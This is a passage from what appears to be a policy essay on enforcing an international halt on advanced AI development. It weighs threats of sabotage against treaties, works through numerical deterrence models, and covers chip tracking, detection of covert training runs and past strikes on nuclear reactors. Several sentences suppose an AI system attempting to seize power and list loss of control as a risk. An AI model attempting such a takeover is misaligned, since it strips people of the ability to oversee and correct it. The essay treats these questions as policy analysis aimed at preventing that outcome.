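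The steps that would make this situation safer also lead towards an Off Switch. Countries could let each other monitor them more closely, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by letting members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. They could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. If some AI systems could already do AI research on their own, countries might have to delete them, which Barnett and Scher admit would be hard to verify. After these steps, each country would know where the others' chips were and be able to shut them down, which is close to what an Off Switch requires.

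They also allow that an AI system's failed attempt to seize power might persuade rivals that their common problem mattered more than their rivalry. Frightened governments could then use the monitoring they had originally set up because they distrusted each other.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under Threat of Sabotage. They rate both risks as low under an Off Switch followed by a halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low rating for war would be hard to defend if members of the halt often had to bomb violators.

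### What an agreement adds

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of attacks on dangerous AI projects to lead states to sign agreements, not to make treaties unnecessary. They reason that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, or to accept inspectors without a pressing reason.

The main thing an agreement adds to threats is an earlier red line. Abecassis would move the line back from advanced AI research to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. But both countries have already crossed a line like that, so a threat alone would have to make a rival dismantle what it owns. That is usually harder than keeping it from building something new, because the rival has to give way in public. The rival would also ask why it should go first. An agreement lets both sides dismantle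 together, so neither has to appear to surrender.

A country would also know from an agreement's numerical limits what it may do, whereas MAIM defines no safe level of activity. A country might slow its research to satisfy its rival and still be attacked because the rival had grown more fearful or the rival's spies had made a mistake.

In the middle range of the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states could settle into either a joint pause or a race, depending on what each expects of the other. A threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive, but it doesn't help either side confirm that the other has stopped. Inspections could, and they would help most in this middle range. They would help less between governments so hostile, or so unworried, that each would race whatever the other did.

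An agreement would do little to strengthen the weakest part of MAIM, which is the willingness to attack a nuclear power. Bombing a Chinese data centre would be about as dangerous for Washington after signing as before. But Washington might face the decision less often if inspectors could clear up false alarms and a longer breakout time gave diplomats months to negotiate.

An agreement could also come before the threat of sabotage, rather than grow out of it as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Barnett and Scher think early agreements against secrecy may be critical even to a system of mutual sabotage, because without them countries could not trust each other not to have hidden projects. They write that a secret data centre would become much less likely if world powers soon began tracking every AI chip. The chips would be far harder to find if those powers waited until each had a reason to hide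 them from the others' saboteurs.

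## A worked model of when a threat deters and when it provokes

The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate why finding hidden chips matters so much to a threat of force, and how the same threat can restrain one government but lead another to hide its chips.

### One government's choice

A government is deciding whether to run a project that the halt forbids. Its choice depends on five quantities:

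- *B* is what the government would gain from finishing the project.
- *p* is the chance that outsiders detect the project in time.
- *q* is the chance that, having detected it, they carry out the strike.
- *s* is the chance that the strike stops the project.
- *C* is what a strike would cost the government besides the project itself, such as dead staff, lost chips and humiliation.

The chance of a strike is *pq*, and the chance that a strike ends the project is *pqs*. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − *pqs*)*B* − *pqC*. For now, complying is worth 0.

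Let *B* be 10, *C* 20, *p* 0.8, *q* 0.5 and *s* 0.9. If the government cheats, it has a 64% chance of keeping its project, for an expected gain of 6.4, and a 40% chance of suffering a strike, for an expected loss of 8. Cheating is therefore worth −1.6, so the government complies, even though the enforcers would act on only half of the violations they detected. With these values of *B*, *C* and *s*, the threat deters as long as the chance of a strike is above about 34%.

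Most of the deterrence here comes from *C*. If a strike destroyed the project and did no other harm, cheating would be worth 6.4. But the model leaves out what the government spends on the project. If the government had to spend 7 at the start, the prospect of losing the project would be enough to deter it.

Now suppose the government can hide the project well enough to lower *p* to 0.5. The chance of a strike falls to 25%, and cheating is worth +2.75. The government cheats, even though the enforcers are as determined and well armed as before. It would pay up to 2.75 for the tunnels and false paperwork that hide the project. To deter it again without better detection, the enforcers would have to act on at least 69% of the violations they found.

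So far, the model has assumed that a government that complies is never attacked. Suppose instead that a compliant government thinks there is still a 10% chance of an attack, because inspectors make mistakes or because an enemy might use the halt as an excuse. Complying is now worth −2, which is worse than the −1.6 from cheating. With the original numbers, the government complies only if it thinks the chance of an unjustified attack is below 8%.

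This comparison assumes that a cheater escapes the unjustified attacks, perhaps because a government that complies has to declare its sites. If those attacks were just as likely to hit an undetected cheater, cheating would be worth about −2.2 and the government would still narrowly prefer to comply. The extra danger of cheating is what deters the government, so even a terrible punishment would give it no reason to comply if complying were equally dangerous.

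In these examples, the government would have cheated even without a threat, since the project is worth 10, so the threat can fail but does not create the wish to cheat. A threat can create that wish in a country that has no interest in superintelligence and would otherwise have complied willingly. If that country also sees a 10% chance of an unjustified attack, its expected loss from complying is 2. If burying some of its chips adds a loss of 0.5 but halves the chance of an attack, its total expected loss falls to 1.5. The threat therefore leads it to keep a secret stock of chips.

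### A threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic logic in the 1960s. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he wrote that for a threat to change someone's behaviour, the pain has to "appear contingent on his behavior", so the threat needs a matching assurance that he can avoid the pain. A gunman who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other person stops. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, concludes that a threat without this promise may push its target into the act it was meant to prevent.

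The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise to hold back if the target complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma. Suppose the enforcers move bombers closer and let commanders attack without waiting for approval, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6. The value of cheating falls from −1.6 to −3.9. But if these measures also make an unjustified attack 12 percentage points more likely, they do slightly more harm than good.

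Even an enforcer who means to keep the promise can break it, partly because governments usually want several things from an enemy at once. Pauly recounts that in 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in return for five American detainees. Iran freed them, and the money went to Qatar. Before Iran could use it, Iran-backed Hamas attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again. A country that surrendered its AI chips might similarly face the same sanctions because of its human rights record.

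Enforcers can also lose control of their allies. When a British garrison surrendered at Fort William Henry in 1757, the French general promised it safe passage. His Native American allies had come for plunder and felt cheated by the terms, and they attacked the retreating column. MIRI's Article XII carries a similar risk, because any member may strike. If five countries had the means and each had a 2% chance of attacking a compliant state by mistake, that state would face nearly a 10% chance of attack. This is above the model's 8% limit, so the state would have reason to hide even if it trusted each of the five individually.

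Confessing can be dangerous too. A government that admits to one secret cluster may convince its accusers that it has others, so it may prefer to admit nothing.

Pauly suggests a remedy for each of these problems. Enforcers can attach separate punishments to separate demands, show that they can restrain their partners, and tell the target what the enforcers already know, so that a confession reveals little. A halt agreement could apply the second remedy by requiring the Executive Council to approve every strike. That would make complying safer, but it would also lower *q*, since the Council might not approve.

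Threats in general have a poor record, with American ones succeeding between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly thinks it is harder to make a target change course than to stop it from starting something, partly because the target may doubt that complying will end pressure already under way. A halt would need both kinds of threat, one to keep countries from starting forbidden training and another to make them hand over clusters they already own. The low success rates are a better guide to the second kind, so enforcers should worry most about the clusters.

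### Why rivals attack early

Assurance is one kind of commitment problem. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is so costly that both sides should prefer some peaceful deal, including the one the loser would have to accept afterwards. He gives two main reasons why sensible leaders might fight anyway. Each side hides information about its strength and resolve, and neither can always be trusted to keep the deal.

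Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't punish the other for breaking the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear of a surprise attack often causes wars by itself, and thinks preventive motives matter more.

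In his model of preventive war, one state is growing stronger. Let *w*₁ be its chance of winning a war now and *w*₂ its chance from next year on. Its rival values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, and war would cost the rival *K*. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, the rival does better by attacking now if

δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *K*(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9, a rise from 50% to 55% gives the rival no reason to attack, but a rise from 50% to 60% gives it one unless losses from the war would exceed 40% of the value of everything in dispute. A small change in strength matters so much because the stronger state can demand better terms every year from then on.

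In Fearon's account, the rival fears the peace it would have to accept later. It need not expect an invasion, and it may understand the rising state's intentions perfectly. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies the various commitment problems that Fearon describes.

Superintelligence could cause an extreme shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's argument, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. Rivals might happily accept that country's success if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone. The essay suggests two ways to make such a guarantee believable. Better lie detectors could test whether leaders meant to keep their word, or developers could build a superintelligence that refused to help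 its own country overpower others. Rivals would still need to inspect the detector or the AI system, so secrecy would again be a problem.

Fearon notes that a rising state can also avoid preventive war by giving up some of the source of its new strength, as European powers sometimes let their rivals gain territory to balance their own conquests. An AI halt would similarly prevent the next shift in power. As long as everyone believed the halt was holding, rivals would have much less reason for preventive war.

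### Attacking a country that has done nothing wrong

Fearon's preventive war model assumes that both sides can see power shifting. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask what happens when a state can arm in secret. If everyone can see the decision to arm, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace holds. If arming can stay hidden, a state may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

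Weapons take time to build, so an attack can stop them before they are finished. A political scientist explained in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva that preventive war in the model depends on how cheap and effective an attack would be and how uncertain the attacker is about the other side's programme.

The same logic applies to inspections that find nothing. Suppose the enforcers initially think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating. If inspectors catch 80% of secret projects, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5%. If they catch only half, it lowers the chance to about 11%.

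Suppose also that the enforcers would lose 8 by striking, that a strike would work nine times in ten, and that stopping a real project would save them 100. They gain by attacking whenever they think the chance of cheating is above about 9%. They therefore leave the country alone after a clean report from the better inspectors but bomb it after one from the weaker inspectors, and in eight out of nine such cases the country was not cheating. If they would lose only 4 by striking, they would attack even after a clean report from the better inspectors.

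Weak detection therefore makes cheating more attractive and honesty less safe. Cheaper and more accurate weapons make the threat more credible, but they also reduce the evidence enforcers need before they attack.

### Models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice that rivals would face without a halt. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. If either speeds up, both suffer a shared harm *D*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

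Let *F* be the payoff for arriving first, *L* the payoff for the other country, and *x* the chance that a country keeping to the normal pace still beats a faster rival. When its rival holds back, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *L*) by speeding up, before counting the shared cost *D*. If *F* is 10, *L* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 1.6. When *D* is below 1.6, each country speeds up whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. When *D* is above 1.6, joint restraint is stable.

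But a joint race stays stable too, however large *D* is. Once one country speeds up, both face the full risk of disaster, so the other gains nothing by going slowly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, each state would pause even if the other raced, provided the disaster was bad enough. The difference matters for enforcement. If a rival leaves the halt and its race already makes disaster as likely as it can get, fear of disaster alone cannot keep a country in.

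Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far away, because what countries earn in the meantime matters more. With the same payoffs and *D* at 1, restraint requires the normal pace to earn about 0.07 more per round than the fast one if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.6 more if the chance is 50%. Countries can also agree that if anyone speeds up, everyone will race from then on, but this works only if they can detect the first breach.

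In Root's model, the United States and China both choose sabotage when they play the game only once, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. This is a bad sign for MAIM, whose supporters hope that the expectation of sabotage will make actual sabotage rare.

Root found that shared dangers could still make cooperation possible, but other work casts doubt on that. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a race in which faster development makes a worldwide catastrophe more likely, and finds that the shared danger does not stop the race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives the reasoning: everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize. A country that expects its rival to cause the same danger anyway gains nothing by leaving the prize to that rival.

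This argument holds only if the rival would go ahead. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival holds back can avoid the shared harm by holding back too. An enforced halt is meant to put governments in that position, and whether it succeeds depends on what they believe about one another.

### What the models leave out

Leaders act on their own guesses about *p* and *q*, which may be wrong. If the enforcers would act on half of the violations they detect but the target thinks they would act on only 30%, the target values cheating at +3 and goes ahead. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* quotes a Joseph Conrad novel in which a chemist carries explosives that he can set off by squeezing a rubber ball, and is safe from the London police only as long as they believe he would do it.

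Correcting a rival's mistaken belief can mean giving up a military advantage. Fearon notes that before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain its plans without making them less likely to work. Enforcers would have the same problem if they showed a government how they had found its hidden data centre. The government would believe they could find such sites, but it would then hide the next one better.

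The models also treat each country as one person. A president might gain or lose from a crisis in ways that his country does not. If giving way to a foreign ultimatum would lower his payoff by 3 because of politics at home, complying is worth −3 to him, so he cheats, which is worth −1.6. This favours a general rule announced years in advance over a public demand aimed at one country. Domestic politics also affects the enforcers' promises. In 2017, for example, Congress limited the US president's power to lift sanctions on Russia.

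Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same dangers, and list this assumption among the model's limitations. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 3 and the other puts it at 1. With the earlier payoffs, the less worried government speeds up whatever the other does. The more worried government can foresee this, so it speeds up too, even though it dreads a race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) rejects the usual label for the race. A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and that depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a leader expects to gain 10 from a superintelligence that works, but sees a 10% chance of a disaster in which he would lose 100. The project's expected value to him is −1 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so no threat is needed to deter him.

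A leader who sees no danger and expects superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy might value it at 100. With *C* still at 20, the chance of a strike would have to be above 91% to deter him. If he valued it at more than 200, even knowing that a strike would come would not deter him, because one strike in ten fails. The enforcers could then only destroy the project and be ready to do it again.

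## Whether a violation would be seen in time

A threat to destroy data centres can stop a project only if somebody finds it before training ends. Bombing the data centre after that would destroy the chips, but the model is a file, and its owners will probably have copied it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the leading open models take up around a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and that normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a handful.

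In the worked model, with its original numbers, the government complies only if it thinks the enforcers have at least a 69% chance of finding its project in time. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 72% chance of finding a year-long project before it finishes, which is just enough to deter the government. But if they need three months to confirm what they have found, argue about it and launch a strike, a discovery in the last three months comes too late. Their chance of finding the project in time falls to 61%, and the government cheats. With the same delay, they could not stop a project that took only three months.

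### What gives a large project away

One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to Scher and colleagues. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate that 100,000 of these chips and their servers need about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images.

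Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best sign of a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a row of them stands out from above. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide are above that size, few enough for inspectors to visit. Smaller sites are far more numerous and look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

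Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a data centre contains many specialised parts besides its chips, so suppliers' records can also point to a site that its owner never declared. Builders and technicians talk, and some may report what they know. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Sudden scientific or military progress might also reveal a secret model, but by then the enforcers would be too late.

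### Counting chips

MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) relies more on accounting for chips than on searching for buildings. Each member would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

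Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling enough chips for a quick breakout.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic compared with the timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix. They expect sites with 10,000 chips or more to be registered on the first day, sites with 1,000 by day 10 and sites with 100 by day 100. Clusters near the 16-chip limit would take until the second year.

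Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the chips they know about, since they can cut the power to a declared site as a last resort. They also think monitors could track new chips, because so few companies can make them. The difficulty is existing chips that nobody declares. If no new chips leak out, the enforcers have to solve this problem only once, at the start of the halt.

### How long a forbidden run takes

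The draft limits any run to 10²⁴ operations, an unmonitored run to 10²² and an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-class chips. An H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so 10²⁴ operations take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or roughly 29,000 chip-days.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
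| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years | 495 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use faster, less precise arithmetic, which cuts these times by more than half. By their figures, 1,000 chips would break the cap in 12 days and 16 chips in two years. The 16-chip limit works under either assumption, because somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach 10²² operations within weeks but would need years to reach 10²⁴.

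The top row is more troubling. A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips would break the cap the same day. Everyone would know, but no coalition could decide on an air strike that fast. The cap therefore works better as a warning that somebody is heading for something larger than as a limit that air strikes could enforce. After the warning, the enforcers have until the project produces a dangerous system, which is nine and a half months if such a system takes 10²⁷ operations and three days if it takes 10²⁵.

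The cap is set so low mainly because nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A low cap also means that the enforcers could miss a small violation for a while without disaster, provided that the number of operations needed for a dangerous system stayed high. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the cap in a month, but would need eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

### How better algorithms shrink the project

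Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of sixty.

Training a frontier model may also already take less compute than many people had assumed. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered his post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

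A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes a month on 100,000 chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could produce an equally capable model in a month with 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. If they improve sixfold a year, the figures are 17,000, 2,800 and 460. At the slower rate, the project would drop below 10,000 chips, where satellites begin to have trouble detecting it, after about two years, and would fit within the 16-chip limit after about eight. At the faster rate, it would reach those points after about 15 months and five years.

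These figures assume the developer wants to finish quickly. A developer willing to spend a year on the training run would need only about 8,000 chips today. But the figures cover a single run, and a developer also needs computing power for earlier experiments. A model like the Claudes of 2026 is also not a superintelligence.

McCandlish's figure alarmed some people who favour agreements based on computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for such agreements, and another reader concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware there, replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. McCandlish's figure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have taken more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable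 models, might have needed 3×10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could bring this down to 10²⁶. He is right that the answer depends on the computation needed, but his own guess implies a threefold drop in that amount within about a year.

A higher cap would make violations easier to catch. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would tie up 100,000 chips for more than nine months. But that cap would have done little to stop the progress of 2026, because it would have allowed most of Anthropic's models from that year, although the largest would have needed a licence.

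MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms would help a great deal even if it only partly succeeded. If it slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.2-fold, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need 10,000 after about 13 years instead of two. But a single new idea can undo years of this slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Barnett warns that the ban would also be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, since it relies largely on tracking human researchers.

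He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can collect chips late, at great expense, but they can't make people forget a published method. If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, governments enforcing a halt that began two years from now would have to find projects using between a ninth and a thirty-sixth as much compute as those they would need to find today.

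### Chips that nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

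They treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single site of that size would use more power than many cities, so nobody could hide it for long. But 10,000 chips, 1% of the missing total, would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 chips if the owners did not try to hide them. If the owners did try, secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could not be ruled out, though those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate for unhidden sites rests on one study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

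Barnett describes how the untracked stock of chips could grow before a halt begins. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Smuggling leaves few of the sales records that investigators rely on. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips to keep some outside the count. Others may have AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let foreign inspectors near them. Such a government might be honest, but it could not prove this to a rival. In the earlier example about inspections that find nothing, the enforcers bomb honest countries because they cannot tell them from cheats.

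Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and thinks wide proliferation might be permanent in practice. He sees no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act now, whether or not they ever want a halt. They could trace existing stocks, require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would improve the chance of detection without requiring threats.

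### The odds of finding a covert project

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters assume that China begins secretly diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage a reader quotes under *Additional Research for Plan A*. The forecasters put an 80% chance on the true figure falling within that range.

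Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the result more favorably: the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But a secret project's capacity depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. If 0.1% of today's 20 million chips were missing, the project would have 20,000 and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in five months. With 1.4%, it would have 280,000 and need about ten days. The forecasters' median estimate of missing chips is larger still, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because they expect the world to have many more chips by the time of the deal.

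The word "unambiguous" also matters, because American spies might well have strong suspicions about a diversion long before they had proof. A coalition that acted on suspicion would catch more cheats in time but also bomb more innocent sites, while waiting for proof might let the training run finish.

Estimates of how soon anyone would find a hidden site are scarcer. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but most of those are already public knowledge. One participant in the online debate over Plan A put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. He gave no time limit, and he assumed that the great powers had already dismantled the chip industry. Even under that assumption, his figure is only slightly above the 69% that the worked model requires. The Plan A team admits that its members disagreed about covert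 projects, and it lists the subject among those that most need research.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that people worry about secret cheating when the open collapse of a deal is the bigger risk. Enforcers wouldn't need spies to detect an open collapse, but it could leave them very little time to act, as the top row of the table shows. The plan would prepare for this with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could quickly destroy the other's computing power.

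### Whether the threat causes the hiding

Governments and companies already hide chips, though nobody has threatened to bomb them. Smugglers have brought H100s into China despite American export controls, for which the penalties are fines, prison and lost business. A government can start stockpiling as soon as it expects any ban, and armed forces keep their computers secret for reasons unrelated to a halt. So a coalition that renounced force would still face a large stock of hidden chips.

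Fear of AI would not remove the temptation to cheat either. Two governments that feared superintelligence might agree on a very low cap, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it slightly.

The threat of force could still lead countries to hide more chips. If a wary country with a million chips hid 5% of them as insurance, those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two months, so its rivals would have to treat them as a possible breakout. The threat would give governments a reason to declare all their chips if the coalition reliably spared declared sites and bombed only secret ones, but they would hide more if they expected the register to be used as a target list.

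The timing of a threat probably matters more than its wording. A country can hold back chips that nobody has counted far more easily than it can remove chips from a register that inspectors check every few months. A threat announced after the count would therefore cause much less hiding than one announced years before it. This is a drawback of Yudkowsky's plan to announce the threat well in advance, because early publicity also gives suspicious governments the most time to prepare. Counting first would avoid much of this problem, if countries would agree to a count before they knew the penalties.

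### What to measure

The most useful figure would be the number of chips unaccounted for. Auditors would estimate it by taking the number of chips that factories have made and subtracting those that owners have declared or verifiably destroyed. If the remainder, including its margin of error, came to a few thousand, a secret project on the scale of 2026's leading models would take years. If it stayed near a million, enforcers could have little confidence of seeing a violation in time.

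Governments could also test how well they detect hidden clusters. A country that had joined the halt would set up clusters of known size on its own territory, tell only a referee, and see how many the other governments found and how quickly. If they found ten out of ten, they could be 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 74% for sites like those. The rate for real violations would be lower, because a government determined to cheat would hide its sites better than a volunteer would. The enforcers could publish their success rate to make the threat more believable without revealing how they found the sites.

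Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could measure progress in algorithms because they would see every declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If models trained with the same amount of computation kept getting better, the research ban would be failing and the 16-chip limit would have to be lowered.

Breakout time is harder to estimate. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how long a country would need to make its own chips, build a data centre and reach a given level of AI, starting from different positions. Engineers could estimate most of that, but not how much computation a dangerous system needs. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and the halt would forbid training larger models to find out.

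## What past strikes did to weapons programmes

Nobody has bombed a data centre to stop a training run, so the closest evidence on whether force drives forbidden work into hiding comes from nuclear programmes. A country can make the explosive for a nuclear bomb by running a reactor and extracting plutonium from the used fuel, or by enriching uranium. Enrichment spins uranium as a gas in thousands of centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%.

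### Iraq's reactor, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had started running. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* puts the deaths at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Several senior officials under George W. Bush believed it had probably spared the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's programme.

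His first reason is that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. The most advanced bomb design needs 5 kilograms, so by the Iraqi estimate the reactor could have supplied one bomb every two and a half years at best. Making the plutonium secretly would also have been very hard. To make enough for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. If either group had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

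After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq worked elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their buildings. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures are uncertain because much of the detail about the programme comes from Khidhir Hamza, one of its scientists. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a professional liar, and a former inspector accused him of exaggerating.

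Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. By her account, summarised in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the earlier programme was drifting, and political support for a bomb was "inconsistent at best". Reiter, by contrast, repeats Hamza's story that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether the raid drove an existing bomb project into hiding or gave Saddam a reason to start one.

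Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the raid, as Reiter acknowledges. He argues that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Reiter answers that Iraq still had so many problems with weapon design that it probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 by either route. He also cites Jafar's estimate that the centrifuges would have been ready in 1993 or 1994.

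Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor probably did slow Iraq's work on plutonium. It also made Israel lose sight of the programme, because French technicians had watched Osirak every day and no foreigner was watching its successor. The war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait later interrupted the programme, but Israel could not have counted on that in 1981. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes Osirak as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

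### Syria's reactor, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet running. Fuhrmann writes that Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and that few leaders condemned the attack. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again.

Israel's raid on Syria is the strongest example in favour of force. George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request that the United States bomb the site, because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning or public justification. Israel attacked without either, and there was little blowback. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, which may have helped by letting the Syrian government avoid a public humiliation that it might have felt bound to avenge. Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement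 would require an attacker to publish its reasons. That would reassure other countries but make it harder for the target to pretend that nothing had happened.

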